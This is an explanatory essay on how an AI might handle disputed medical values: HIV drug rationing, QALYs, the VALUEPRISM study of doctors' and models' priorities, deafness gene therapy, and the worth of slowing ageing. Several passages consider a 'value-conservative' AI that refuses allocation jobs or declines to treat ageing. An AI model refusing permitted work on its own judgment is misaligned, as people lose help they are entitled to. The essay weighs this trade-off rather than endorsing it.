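Lenacapavir is a drug injected twice a year to prevent HIV infection. UNAIDS (2026), the United Nations programme on HIV, puts its effectiveness at 96% or more. Zambia and Eswatini began offering it on 1 December 2025, and six more African countries had followed by the end of April. aidsmap's *Nearly 200,000 lenacapavir shots given across Africa, but supply issues pose challenges* notes that rich and poor countries rarely launch a drug at the same time.

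To bring the price down, the drug's maker, Gilead, let six generic manufacturers make lenacapavir without paying royalties in 2024, long before its patents run out. *Lenacapavir and Long-Acting HIV PrEP* (2026), a market report from the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), says that two later agreements set the generic price at $40 per person per year. CHAI expects the first generic injections in early 2027. Until then, poorer countries depend on Gilead's own version, which the company says it sells without profit, at a price it does not disclose.

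The United States and the Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, pay for most of the supply. In April 2026 they raised their target from two million people to three million by the end of 2028 (The Global Fund's *U.S. and Global Fund Expand Commitment to Long-Acting HIV Prevention* (2026)). CHAI estimates that about 20 million people a year need such protection. At $40 per person, injections for all of them would cost $800 million a year, not including clinics and staff.

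By mid-2026 nearly 66,000 people in nine African countries had started on the drug, and several countries were running short. Eswatini turned new clients away to keep 10,000 doses for people due a second injection. It gave priority to adolescent girls, young women, and pregnant and breastfeeding women. Kenya worked through clinics and drop-in centres that already served sex workers, gay and bisexual men, and people who inject drugs. Each country had good reasons, but someone who knew all the facts about infection rates could still object to either choice. Some people would want young women protected first, and some would object on moral grounds to giving scarce doses to people who inject drugs.

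Relations between governments also affect who is protected. The United States cut its foreign aid in 2025 and has been negotiating health agreements country by country. Health Policy Watch's *One Million More People to Get HIV ‘Miracle’ Drug Lenacapavir* reports that the United States has not offered an agreement to South Africa, which has more people with HIV than any other country, because the two governments are at odds. Zimbabwe rejected the American terms, and a dispute over American access to Zambia's resources has reportedly delayed an agreement with Zambia. All three countries still receive lenacapavir, South Africa through the Global Fund, but CHAI warns that use will grow dramatically only with substantial new funding.

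### Counting benefits in quality-adjusted life-years

Health economists often compare treatments by the quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) they produce. Each year of life gets a weight, from 0 for being dead to 1 for full health. One way to find the weight for an illness is the standard gamble. Researchers ask people to choose between living with the illness and taking a gamble that would restore full health with probability *p* and otherwise kill them at once. If people can't decide between the two when *p* is 0.8, a year with the illness counts as 0.8 of a QALY. The benefit of a treatment to one person is then

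QALYs gained = (years × weight with treatment) − (years × weight without it)

Suppose a health service has $1 million to spend and two groups of patients:

- A thousand people have a mild chronic illness. A $1,000 drug would raise their weight from 0.90 to 0.95 for ten years, a gain of half a QALY each.
- Ten people will soon die. A $100,000 treatment would give each of them 40 years at a weight of 0.8, a gain of 32 QALYs each.

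The money covers everyone in one group and nobody in the other, or some people in both.

| Rule | Mildly ill people treated | Dying people treated | QALYs gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | 1,000 | 0 | 500 |
| Put the worst off first | 0 | 10 | 320 |
| Hold a lottery with equal chances | about 500 | about 5 | about 410 |

Each rule has an advantage and a drawback. Maximising the total does the most good as measured in QALYs, but lets ten people die so that a thousand can feel slightly better. Putting the worst off first saves those ten, but a very expensive treatment for a few desperately ill people can use up the whole budget. A lottery gives everybody the same chance, but takes no account of need. People could agree on every number in the table and still disagree about which row to choose, so the dispute is about values.

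The answer also depends on the quality weights. If the drug raised the mildly ill patients' weight to 0.93 instead of 0.95, treating them would gain only 300 QALYs, and maximising the total would mean saving the dying patients. So even an AI that only calculated QALYs would rely on judgements about how bad each illness is to live with.

The two real treatments differ even more than the invented ones. The price of one Casgevy treatment would buy a year of generic lenacapavir for 55,000 people. If one in a hundred of them would otherwise have caught HIV that year, the drug would prevent about 530 infections. No single agency chooses between the two. American insurers pay for Casgevy and foreign aid pays for most of the lenacapavir, which is largely why the money goes to different people.

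### The objection from disability

Critics of the QALY argue that it discriminates against disabled people. Suppose two people need the same life-saving operation, only one can have it, and each would live another 20 years with it. One uses a wheelchair, and surveys give her condition a quality-of-life weight of 0.7. Saving her produces 14 QALYs and saving the other person produces 20, so anyone maximising the total would let her die. She would be refused the operation because of her disability, on top of the disadvantage of the disability itself. The weight may also be wrong, because many surveys ask the general public to imagine a disability, and people who have one often rate their lives higher than outsiders do.

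Defenders reply that health agencies use QALYs to compare the average effects of treatments across everyone who might receive them, not to choose between two people in a ward. This answers part of the objection, but a drug can still score worse if it extends the lives of people who remain disabled, because each year it adds counts for less. Sickle cell patients could lose out this way if a treatment lengthened their lives but left them in pain.

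A better reply is that giving every year a weight of 1 would also harm disabled people. If a year with severe pain or paralysis counted the same as a year without it, a treatment that relieved the pain or restored movement would count as having no benefit. One compromise counts every added year of life equally and counts improvements in quality separately. The woman in the wheelchair would then have the same claim to the operation as the other patient, and a treatment for pain would still count. But a drug that added a year in good health would score no better than one that added a year in agony, which many patients would disagree with. Every available measure depends on a judgment about how to value life with a disability.

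### How doctors and AI models weigh values

Doctors also face conflicts of values when treating patients, even when price isn't a factor. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALUEPRISM, a test for inferring which values doctors and AI models prioritize from what they recommend. It uses four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly).

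The test has 50 cases, each with two medically reasonable recommendations that cannot both be followed. In one, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient against their will or discharge them. Each recommendation gets a score of 1 for a principle it promotes, −1 for one it violates and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the second recommendation's scores from the first's gives four differences, written Δ. The researchers then find the weights *w* that best fit a person's or model's choices:

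log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + w₃Δ₃ + w₄Δ₄

Here *p* is the share of answers in favor of the first recommendation, and the four terms stand for the four principles. For instance, holding the psychiatric patient violates autonomy, so someone who nearly always chooses discharge in such cases gets a high weight for autonomy. The last step converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Twenty-five American physicians answered all 50 cases and often disagreed. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of them chose the same recommendation. Twelve AI models each answered every case ten times. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times in 82% of cases. The models were no less consistent on cases that divided the physicians. Eight models gave the principles weights within the range that covered nearly all the individual physicians. The other four, including GPT 5.2 and Grok 4,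 gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

In a follow-up, the researchers dropped the instruction to choose, so that models could decline, but about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options. The models usually discussed the values on both sides before settling the conflict for the patient. A value-conservative AI would instead explain the conflict and ask the patient. The models tested were from around the end of 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

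VALUEPRISM can't show how often values conflict in ordinary medicine, because its designers chose cases where they do. They also ruled out obvious third options and made it hard to put off the decision, whereas a real doctor can often run another test or talk to the family. Most doctor's visits probably involve no such dilemma. The measured weights also depend somewhat on who does the scoring. When other physicians rescored the cases, only six of the twelve models kept the same top principle. The physicians were volunteers, mainly from academic medical centres, so doctors elsewhere might divide differently over the same cases.

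### When abundance ends the dispute

Optimists can reply that rationing exists only because treatments are scarce, and advanced AI will make them plentiful. This argument is convincing for drugs that are cheap to manufacture. Once patents lapse, or a company gives up its exclusive rights early as Gilead did, competition can push the price of a pill or injection close to the cost of making it. If lenacapavir reaches 20 million people at $40 a year, Eswatini and Kenya will no longer have to choose whom to protect first. But CHAI notes that many countries may not have access to the generic version.

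Other treatments stay scarce however cheap manufacturing becomes. A donor heart can save only one person, so hospitals have to rank the people waiting for it. AI might one day help to grow replacement organs, which would turn the shortage into a manufacturing problem.

Clinicians' time is also limited. Sparrow and Hatherley (2019), in *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, argue that demand for health care becomes almost infinite once it includes preventing illness. If AI saves doctors time, hospitals may have them see more patients. They also point out that medical advances tend to increase total spending, because people who live longer develop more complicated needs. Their 2019 doubts about what AI could do have held up poorly, but their argument about demand doesn't depend on them. AI could take over much of the diagnosis and paperwork at little cost. Surgery and nursing would remain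 scarce for longer, because they require physical work as well as knowledge.

A plentiful supply also comes too late for some people. Someone who catches HIV in 2026 because they couldn't get a preventive injection won't benefit from the generic version in 2027. A very capable AI could shorten the wait for each new treatment, but if it discovers many treatments quickly, there will be more waiting lists at any one time.

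### Discovering a treatment and distributing it

Discovering a treatment doesn't require a rule about who gets it. An AI could have found the edit behind Casgevy, or the molecule in lenacapavir, without any opinion on whether Kenya or Eswatini set the right priorities. It could then give the discovery to governments and health services, which already decide who gets treatments, though imperfectly.

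In the worked example, the choice of rule changed the total by about a third, from 500 QALYs to 320, while having no treatments would have reduced it to zero. Those figures are invented, but they suggest why discovery may matter more than allocation when several reasonable rules are available. Discovery still isn't enough by itself. Two years after Casgevy was approved, about 70 people had received it, so nearly all the benefit still depended on what happened after the discovery.

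Most sickle cell patients, however, need a treatment that a district hospital could afford and give, and hardly anyone would object to developing one. CRISPR Therapeutics is working on a way to edit stem cells inside the body, which could make treatment possible for more patients. If it also removed the need for a transplant, clinics in Africa could offer it much more easily. An AI could pursue such improvements without ranking patients. It could also forecast demand and get doses to clinics before they run out.

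A strict version of the broad rule would still keep the AI out of distributing scarce doses. A more sensible version would let it carry out priorities set by a legitimate authority, much as a nurse in Eswatini does. The AI could show a health ministry what each rule would achieve and let the ministry choose, but it would have to refuse any job that required it to set the priorities itself. Sparrow and Hatherley expected insurers and care providers to give AI such jobs, letting it decide who gets care and for how long.

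Research also involves some allocation, because somebody has to decide which disease to work on first. An AI that can run thousands of projects at once will face this choice less often than a human laboratory. But clinical trials need volunteers, hospital beds and months of observation, and while those remain scarce, studying one disease sooner will mean studying another later.

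## Treating deafness when some deaf people do not want a cure

Nearly everyone agrees that malaria and sickle cell disease are diseases, so an AI could set out to cure them without deciding what counts as a disease. Deafness from birth is a harder case. In April 2026 the United States approved the first gene therapy for an inherited form of it. Two weeks later the National Association of the Deaf (NAD), an American organisation that deaf people founded in 1880, objected to the very aim of such treatment. *Standing Our Ground* (2026) says the NAD "firmly opposes" using gene therapy to change whether people can hear.

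### How the therapy works

Sound bends tiny bristles on the hair cells of the inner ear. Calcium then flows into the inner hair cells, where a protein called otoferlin responds by helping the cell release a chemical signal onto the auditory nerve. People who inherit two faulty copies of the OTOF gene make no working otoferlin. Their hair cells still detect sound, but the signal never reaches the brain.

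Because the cells are intact, a working copy of the gene can be enough to restore hearing. Harmless viruses carry the gene into the cells. It is too long for one virus, as Schott, Morgan and Schambach (2026) explain in *Sound effects*, so researchers put each half in a separate virus, and a surgeon infuses both into the inner ear. The halves join in cells that receive both. A genetic switch keeps the new gene active only in hair cells.

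The main American-led trial, CHORD, tested a version made by Regeneron. The results cover 20 children aged 10 months to 16 years, all profoundly deaf, meaning they heard nothing softer than about 90 decibels. Regeneron's *Otarmeni™ (lunsotogene parvec-cwha) Approved by FDA as First and Only Gene Therapy* (2026) reports that after 24 weeks, 16 of them could hear sounds of 70 decibels or less, a level at which children don't usually need a cochlear implant. Of the 12 followed for 48 weeks, five had normal hearing and could hear whispers. Common side effects included ear infections, vomiting and dizziness, and the surgery carries a risk of meningitis.

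A larger trial treated 42 people in China and followed them for up to two and a half years. About 90% gained hearing in the treated ear, with no serious side effects from the treatment, according to Mass General Brigham's *Hearing Restoration From Gene Therapy for Inherited Deafness Lasts Years*. Neither trial had an untreated control group, but children with this condition don't start hearing on their own. The long-term effects of gene therapy on language remain unclear, while early cochlear implants have well-established benefits, according to Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) in *Preservation of Distortion Product Otoacoustic Emission After Cochlear Implantation in Children*.

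The FDA's accelerated approval covers both children and adults. The agency may withdraw it unless later results show that the hearing lasts and that speech and quality of life improve. Regeneron provides the drug for free in the United States, though families may have to pay for the operation. In August, Children's Wisconsin became the first American hospital to use the drug since approval, treating two children (WVBO-FM's *Children's Wisconsin first in nation to provide gene therapy* (2026)). European regulators have been reviewing the drug on a fast track since May.

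OTOF deafness affects only about 50 American newborns a year. *Auditory Neuropathy Caused by a Structural Variation in the OTOF Gene* cites a survey of 153,913 newborns in which 1.62 per thousand had hearing loss. At that rate, nearly 6,000 of the roughly 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year would have hearing loss, fewer than 1% of them with the OTOF form. But therapies for other forms are coming. The French company Sensorion gave up its own OTOF therapy in June 2026, citing competition from Regeneron (Jensen (2026), in *Sensorion, citing Regeneron competition, shifts focus to a different hearing loss therapy*). It now has permission for a trial in people with faults in GJB2, a far more common cause of deafness, and expects to treat the first patients in early 2027 (The Hearing Review's *Sensorion Receives French Regulatory Approval to Initiate HearConnex Gene Therapy Trial*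 (2026)).

### The objection, from implants to genes

Deaf people had much of this argument over the cochlear implant, which bypasses the hair cells and stimulates the auditory nerve with electrodes. When the FDA approved implants for children as young as two in 1990, the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) condemned the decision as scientifically and ethically unsound. Many early users who had been born deaf gained little speech, and some clinics told parents not to sign with their children, which left children without a full language, spoken or signed. By 2000 the NAD accepted implants as one option among several and respected parents' right to choose them. Its position on gene therapy is closer to its original position on implants.

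The objection starts from the claim that deaf people who sign are a linguistic minority. They write "Deaf" with a capital letter to mark membership of a culture. American Sign Language has its own grammar, theatre and poetry. A deaf parent writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) called deafness "an overwhelmingly positive part of my life" and credited it with making her a more creative writer. The National Association of the Deaf (NAD) holds that the difficulties of being deaf come from barriers in society and would rather governments spent the money on removing those barriers.

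Infants can't consent, and the people who consent for them usually know little about deaf life. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, many of whom had never met a deaf adult before the diagnosis. The historian Jaipreet Virdi, who is deaf, objects in *Hearing It Out* to "erasure before choice is presented", and she means the individual's choice, not the parents'. The objection is stronger for gene therapy, because a teenager who dislikes an implant can take off the outer part and have silence, whereas the hearing from gene therapy is "on 24/7", as one of the CHORD investigators said in praise of it (HHS's *WTAS*).

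A language also needs people to use it. The linguist Trevor Johnston estimated in 2004 that Australia had only about 6,500 deaf signers, fewer than half the number people had assumed, and warned that implants and genetics could shrink the community further. Each child who gains hearing may be better off, while those who still sign lose schools, interpreters and people to sign with. The philosopher Teresa Blankmeyer Burke and other Deaf scholars discussed the prospect in The Daily Moth's *New type of gene therapy could be "gateway" to treat deafness*, and one asked which gene would be targeted after otoferlin.

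The history of eugenics adds to the suspicion. American eugenicists classed deaf people as "socially inadequate". Gallaudet University's *Faculty experts in biology, philosophy and history consider what gene editing means* reports that in the 1920s even the National Association of the Deaf (NAD) encouraged deaf people not to marry.

### The replies

Defenders of early treatment often appeal to what the philosopher Joel Feinberg called a child's right to an open future. A hearing child can learn to sign at any age, but a child who hears nothing for the first several years will probably never speak easily. Waiting until the child is old enough to decide therefore removes much of the choice. This seems the strongest reply, but hearing parents of a hearing child have little reason to teach sign language, so the option of joining the Deaf community may be mostly theoretical. Teaching every treated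 child to sign would preserve that option with modest effort.

A second reply is that parents already make irreversible choices about their children's language, religion and medical care. The National Deaf Children's Society's *Medical advancements in genetics and interventions to prevent or reduce hearing loss* (2024) recognises families' right to use these treatments. Gallaudet University, whose students are mostly deaf, takes a considerably milder position than the NAD. It acknowledges a range of views in its community and asks that families decide freely and with full information.

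In Flanders, where newborns' hearing is tested and public insurance pays for implants, De Raeve and Wouters (2013) reported that 93% of deaf preschool children had them. In the United States, Sorkin (2013) estimated that only about half of the children who could benefit had one, and blamed low awareness, problems with funding and referral, and opposition from the Deaf community. These figures reflect the wishes of parents, most of them hearing. Wheeler and colleagues (2007) asked 29 British teenagers about their implants. The teenagers were largely positive and did not criticise their parents' decision, but people who had stopped using an implant might have answered differently.

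Deaf adults are more hostile in surveys, but they do not all agree. Middleton, Hewison and Mueller (1998) questioned 87 deaf people at a British conference on the "Deaf Nation", whose attendees were likely to feel strongly about Deaf culture. Fifty-five per cent thought genetic testing for deafness would do more harm than good, and 46% thought its possible use devalued deaf people. The survey is old, and people may view a therapy that gives a living child hearing differently from a test that could prevent a birth.

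### Three accounts of disease

If there were a neutral definition of disease, an AI could apply it without taking a side in the dispute. Christopher Boorse tried to supply one in *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977). He says a part of the body works normally if it contributes to survival and reproduction about as well as it typically does in people of the same sex and age. A disease is an internal state that pushes some function below that typical level. OTOF deafness easily qualifies by his definition, since almost every other child's inner hair cells can signal to the auditory nerve.

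Boorse didn't intend his definition to be used to decide what to treat, though, and an AI can't use it that way. He thought one could call something a disease without implying that anyone should cure it. The definition also doesn't always match what patients want. Most people of 85 have lost some hearing, so the loss may be normal for their age, yet many would be delighted to get their hearing back.

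Jerome Wakefield's *The Concept of Mental Disorder* (1992) defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. An internal mechanism must fail to do what natural selection shaped it to do, and the failure must harm the person by the standards of their culture, which brings values into the definition. OTOF deafness is a dysfunction, but whether it is harmful depends on which culture's standards apply, and a deaf baby with hearing parents can arguably claim both Deaf and hearing culture.

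The social model of disability, which British activists developed in the 1970s, separates impairment from disability. An impairment is a feature of the body, such as a nonfunctioning auditory nerve. Disability is the exclusion that society adds, for example by showing films without captions. The best evidence for applying the model to deafness comes from Martha's Vineyard, an island off Massachusetts where hereditary deafness was common. In *Everyone Here Spoke Sign Language* (1985), the anthropologist Nora Ellen Groce put the island's nineteenth-century rate at about 1 in 155 people, compared with 1 in 5,700 across the country. Hearing islanders learned to sign as a matter of course, and their deaf neighbours married, worked and held office much as they did. The model explains much of what deaf people suffer elsewhere, but it is less helpful to a deaf person who wants to hear music.

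All three accounts are compatible with the same facts about otoferlin. Boorse's is the closest to neutral, but an AI that used it to classify a condition as a disease would still need a reason to cure it. Wakefield's comes closer to supplying that reason because it includes a judgement about harm. The goal "cure disease" therefore contains a value judgement. People overlook it in the case of malaria because they all make the same one.

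### How much ill health is in dispute

Official lists of diseases have been badly wrong before. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and an AI working through the list in 1970 would have tried to cure it. Today many autistic people regard autism as a difference rather than a disorder, and some people say the same of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. Doctors disagree about whether obesity is a disease or a risk factor for other diseases. Some people with achondroplasia, the most common form of dwarfism, see their height as part of who they are, while companies are developing drugs to increase children's growth. In October 2026 a European advisory committee backed one for children aged two and over (The Biotech Times' *Ascendis Pharma's navepegritide wins CHMP backing for achondroplasia* (2026)).

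The Global Burden of Disease study allows a rough estimate of how much ill health such conditions account for. It counts disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they live in poor health, weighted by severity. The world total for 2021 was about 2.9 billion. Hearing loss of every kind accounted for roughly 44 million, autism for 11.5 million and ADHD for about one million, together 2% of the total. Everything the study attributes to high body weight adds about 4.5%, bringing the share to 6.5%.

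Even 2% overestimates what people dispute. Most hearing loss comes with age, and few people who have it belong to a signing culture. Most of the harm from obesity comes through diabetes, heart disease and other illnesses that nobody defends. The survey of newborns is a better guide to inherited deafness from birth. If 1.62 babies per thousand have hearing loss and 56% of those cases are genetic, about 120,000 of the 130 million babies born each year have genetic hearing loss. The burden study counts a year of complete deafness as a loss of about a fifth of a healthy year. Even if all these children were completely deaf for 73 years, each year's births would add about 1.9 million DALYs, less than 0.1% of the annual total.

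Like many QALY weights, these come largely from surveys of the general public. A Deaf critic would rate the loss from deafness lower and blame society for much of it, making the forgone benefit even smaller. The estimate also leaves out ageing, which would far outweigh everything else if it counted as a disease.

### Offering a treatment and eliminating deafness

An AI could give the therapy only to adults who ask for it. Nobody would be deciding for anyone else, and the FDA's approval already covers adults. But adults seem to benefit least. Two of the three adults in the Chinese trial recovered some hearing, but less than the younger participants did. An adult who has never heard speech also has to learn to understand it. Restricting the therapy to adults would therefore give up most of its value. The obvious substitute, a cochlear implant in infancy, raises much the same objection, because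 someone else decides for the child.

Offering it to parents as well would recover that value. The AI could introduce them to deaf adults, explain what the trials leave uncertain, and teach the whole family to sign, whatever they decide. It would have to word its advice carefully, because the NAD is right that medical advice can steer a family unintentionally. It could also provide much of what the NAD asks for instead of gene therapy, such as captions and interpreting everywhere, and hardly anyone would object.

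An AI that set out to eliminate deafness would measure success by how few deaf people were left. It would have reason to test every newborn's genes, since babies with OTOF deafness often pass the standard hearing test. It would need treatments for deafness linked to more than 150 genes, and might find it cheaper to select embryos. It would count a Deaf couple who declined treatment for their child as a failure, so it would have an incentive to keep pressing them. Its goal would also give it no reason to keep a school for signing children open.

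However, the two policies might have nearly the same effect on the signing community. Suppose that 92% of deaf children have hearing parents, that a therapy exists for all of them, and that hearing parents accept it as often as families in Flanders accept implants. Then about 86% of deaf children would be treated even if every deaf parent refused. Letting parents choose protects the Deaf couple from pressure, but it can't guarantee that their child will have enough other people to sign with.

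## Slowing ageing and extending life

Disputed conditions such as deafness and autism make up only a few per cent of the world's ill health, but that estimate leaves out ageing. Heart disease, many cancers and dementia become far more common with age, and hardly anyone objects to curing them. A drug that slowed ageing would delay all three. It would also let people live much longer, which many people say they don't want.

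### Why curing one disease adds so little

*The price of curing cancer* (Gandjour, 2021) estimates that life expectancy at birth in Germany would rise by only 3.25 years if nobody there got cancer again. American estimates are lower, at two to three years. *Disease Prevention*, a Dutch study, puts the gain for men at 4.1 years and calculates that their lifetime spending on nursing and residential care would rise by about 30%, because more of them would live long enough to need it.

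These gains are small because a person saved from cancer at 80 is still 80 and will probably die of something else fairly soon. An adult's risk of dying within the year doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose a cure prevented a quarter of deaths at every age, which is about cancer's share in rich countries. Everyone would then face the risk that someone about three years younger faces today. More generally,

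years gained ≈ 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − share of deaths prevented))

Preventing half of all deaths at each age would add about eight years to the average lifespan. Even preventing nine in ten would add only about 27 years, raising an average of 80 to about 107.

David Gems, a biologist of ageing at University College London, compares doctors who treat old people to Heracles fighting the Hydra, which grew two heads for each one he cut off. A patient survives heart trouble thanks to blood pressure drugs, then gets cancer and dementia. Gems (2011) points out in *Tragedy and delight* that even the eradication of smallpox must have made Alzheimer's disease more common, because more people lived long enough to develop it.

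National statistics show the same difficulty. Farrelly (2024), in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, quotes a study that found gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990. Its researchers think that at most 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension is implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing. Even in Hong Kong, which has the world's longest-lived population, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 can expect to reach 100 (Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit*). Such forecasts have failed before. In the 1960s, many experts thought the gains were nearly exhausted, shortly before deaths from heart disease began to fall steeply (*Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*). An AI that transformed medicine could prove the current forecasts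 wrong too, but probably only by treating ageing.

### What slowing ageing would be worth

Economists have tried to estimate the monetary value of slowing ageing. Ashwin, Ellison and Scott (2025), in *The Value of Healthy Longevity and Increasing Returns to Tackling Ageing*, sorted 305 diseases and injuries by the ages at which they harm Americans most. For each one, they took the disability-adjusted life-years lost per person at every age, rescaled the figures so that only the age pattern mattered, and used an algorithm to group similar patterns. Of the four resulting groups, three have a burden that peaks in infancy, early adulthood or later adulthood. The burden of the fourth, the ageing-related diseases, keeps rising with age. This group includes heart disease, type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease, dementia and a number of cancers, but only about half of all chronic diseases. Multiple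 sclerosis and ovarian cancer, for example, belong to the later-adult group.

Ashwin and colleagues then estimated what Americans would pay to reduce each group. The people in their model decide how much to work, spend and save over a lifetime, and they enjoy their money and leisure more when they are healthy. To find what someone would pay for a medical improvement, the model adds up the following amount for every year ahead:

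D × [v × ΔS + S × (ΔH / H) × e]

- D shrinks the value of later years, by 2% a year.
- v is the money value of being alive for that year.
- S is the person's chance of still being alive then, and ΔS is how much the improvement raises it.
- H is the person's health that year, and ΔH is how much the improvement raises it.
- e is the money value of what the person enjoys that year.

The ΔS term is the value of living longer, and the ΔH term is the value of being healthier while alive. Ashwin and colleagues scaled the results to a value of about $11.5 million per statistical life, a measure of what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death.

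In this model, reducing ageing-related disease by one percentage point is worth at least ten times as much as the same reduction in any other disease group. Each further point is also worth more than the one before, whereas in the other groups the value stays level or falls slightly. This is partly because of the formula for years gained, in which preventing half of all deaths adds about eight years, and preventing half of the remaining deaths adds another eight with only half as many percentage points. Ageing-related diseases also disable people at the same ages that they kill them, and someone who expects to be alive at 90 will pay more to be healthy then. This accounts for about half of the rise in value.

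The tenfold figure doesn't show how much benefit a value-conservative AI would give up, because it includes curing heart disease and dementia, which few people would oppose. The rising returns are a bigger problem for the optimists. Early progress against these diseases mostly helps more people reach 90, which many people want, but later progress is worth more per step and takes people well past 100, where the disputes begin.

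The undisputed part of the benefit would be better health within a normal lifespan. *All's Well That Ages Well* (Ellison, Scott and Sinclair, 2021) estimates the monetary value of this part separately, using four cases named after fictional characters. One is named after the Struldbruggs of *Gulliver's Travels*, who never die but keep getting frailer.

| Case | What changes | Value of the first extra year to a 40-year-old |
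|---|---|---|
| Struldbrugg | Life is longer, but health declines as it does now | $199,000–232,000 |
| Dorian Gray | Health is better, but life is no longer | $430,000–473,000 |
| Peter Pan | Ageing is slower throughout adult life | $334,000 |
| Wolverine | A treatment at 65 reverses some ageing | $229,000 |

In the Dorian Gray case the extra year is added to *healthy* life expectancy, and in the others it is added to life expectancy. The healthy year is the most valuable and the least likely to meet objections, but Americans in this model live 78.9 years on average, 68.5 of them in good health, so medicine could add only about ten healthy years without lengthening life. Slower ageing can keep adding years. *The economic value of targeting aging* (Scott, Ellison and Sinclair, 2021) values a slowdown that adds one year to American life expectancy at $38 trillion, and one that adds ten years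 at $367 trillion. *International gains to achieving healthy longevity* (Scott, Ashwin and colleagues) compares several countries and puts the benefit of one added year at about 4% to 5% of GDP annually.

It may also be impossible to get the Dorian Gray result without lengthening life. Gems notes that treatments that delay age-related illness in laboratory animals also extend their lives. Avoiding obesity and inactivity might achieve part of that result, but he thinks ageing and its diseases are too closely linked for medicine to remove one and leave the other.

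### How much of the gain depends on rejuvenation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) considers much larger gains. He asks how much risk people now alive should accept to get superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The average person has about 40 years left. In one scenario, superintelligence raises this only to 60 years, perhaps because it doesn't change the underlying process of ageing. In another, rejuvenation medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live another 1/0.0007 years, or about 1,400, and most deaths would come from accidents and other external causes.

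Bostrom's figures imply that rejuvenation would supply 1,340 of the 1,360 years gained, or 98.5%, though he doesn't calculate this share himself. Medicine that didn't affect ageing would supply the other 20 years.

That figure treats a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and in Bostrom's middle case each year counts for 3% less than the one before. If a person has the same chance *m* of dying every year, the discounted number of years they can expect is

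1 / (m + 0.03)

| Scenario | Yearly risk of death (m) | Expected years | Discounted years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No superintelligence | 1/40 | 40 | 18.2 |
| Ageing left alone | 1/60 | 60 | 21.4 |
| Rejuvenation | 1/1,400 | 1,400 | 32.6 |

The total gain is now 14.4 discounted years, from 18.2 to 32.6. Rejuvenation accounts for 11.1 of those years, or about 77%. With Bostrom's lower discount rate of 1.5%, it accounts for 83% of the gain.

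A constant risk of death is a realistic assumption for a rejuvenated person but not for people today, who mostly die old. If everyone in the first two rows instead lived exactly 40 or 60 more years, their totals at a 3% discount rate would be 23.3 and 27.8, and rejuvenation would supply only about half of the gain. So if Bostrom is right about what medicine could do, an AI that refused to treat ageing would deny people between half and nearly all of the extra years. However, *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, a 2025 article, argues that none of the leading proposals is likely to let people live as long as they like, because the body is so complex that holding back ageing would probably cause serious side effects.

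Bostrom's model has drawn strong criticism, mostly for the risks it seems to justify. In the model, if rejuvenation works, launching superintelligence raises the life expectancy of people now alive as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If people gain only 20 extra years of life, the limit drops to 33%. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today and says nothing about their consent. He expects most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Bostrom says in his paper that he examines only the person-affecting view and leaves the impersonal one for later work.

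Some of the objections also affect how much a value-conservative AI would forgo. Readers of the version of *Optimal timing for superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong asked why everyone would get the longer life. If only one person in ten did, rejuvenation would still account for 87% of the undiscounted gain, but only about a quarter of the discounted gain in the table. Others complained that Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely longevity medicine is to arrive without superintelligence. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, but that progress has been slow so far. Readers also called the 1,400-year figure arbitrary, and Bostrom agreed that he had picked it mainly as an illustration.

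A different objection is that a life can be full, so that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond that does a person little good. Nearly all of the 1,340 years would then be worth very little. Bostrom answers that people who hold this view are probably thinking of the pain, loneliness and frailty that now come with old age, which rejuvenation would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but we can't infer from it how anyone would feel at 500.

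### How the question changes the answer

Surveys differ widely on how many people want a longer life. For the best-known survey, *Living to 120 and Beyond*, Pew Research Center telephoned 2,012 American adults in 2013 and deliberately left it vague how healthy people would be at 120. Donner, Fortney and colleagues (2016) suspected that people were picturing decades of frailty, so for *Great Desire for Extended Life and Health amongst the American Public* they asked 1,000 people online to imagine staying young in mind and body.

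There are two more recent polls. Public Policy Polling's *National Survey Results* (2025) covers 755 registered voters and comes from the website of the Alliance for Longevity Initiatives, an advocacy group. *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 adults that National Geographic commissioned. McKeever paraphrases the questions, so the original wording may have differed.

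| Survey | Question, slightly shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Would you want treatments that slow ageing and let you live to at least 120? | 38% yes, 56% no |
| Donner and colleagues | With mental and physical youth guaranteed, would you like to live to 85, 120, 150 or indefinitely? | 80% chose 120 or more |
| Public Policy Polling | Should human lifespan continue to increase if further medical and technological innovations allow it? | 76% yes, 8% no |
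| Public Policy Polling | If you and your loved ones stayed in good health, how long would you want to live? | 69% said 80 to 100, 17% said over 100 |
| Public Policy Polling | Do you support research that treats cellular ageing in order to reverse, prevent or delay diseases? | 80% support, 9% oppose |
| McKeever | Would you accept a shorter life if it were free from physical and mental decline? | 64% yes |
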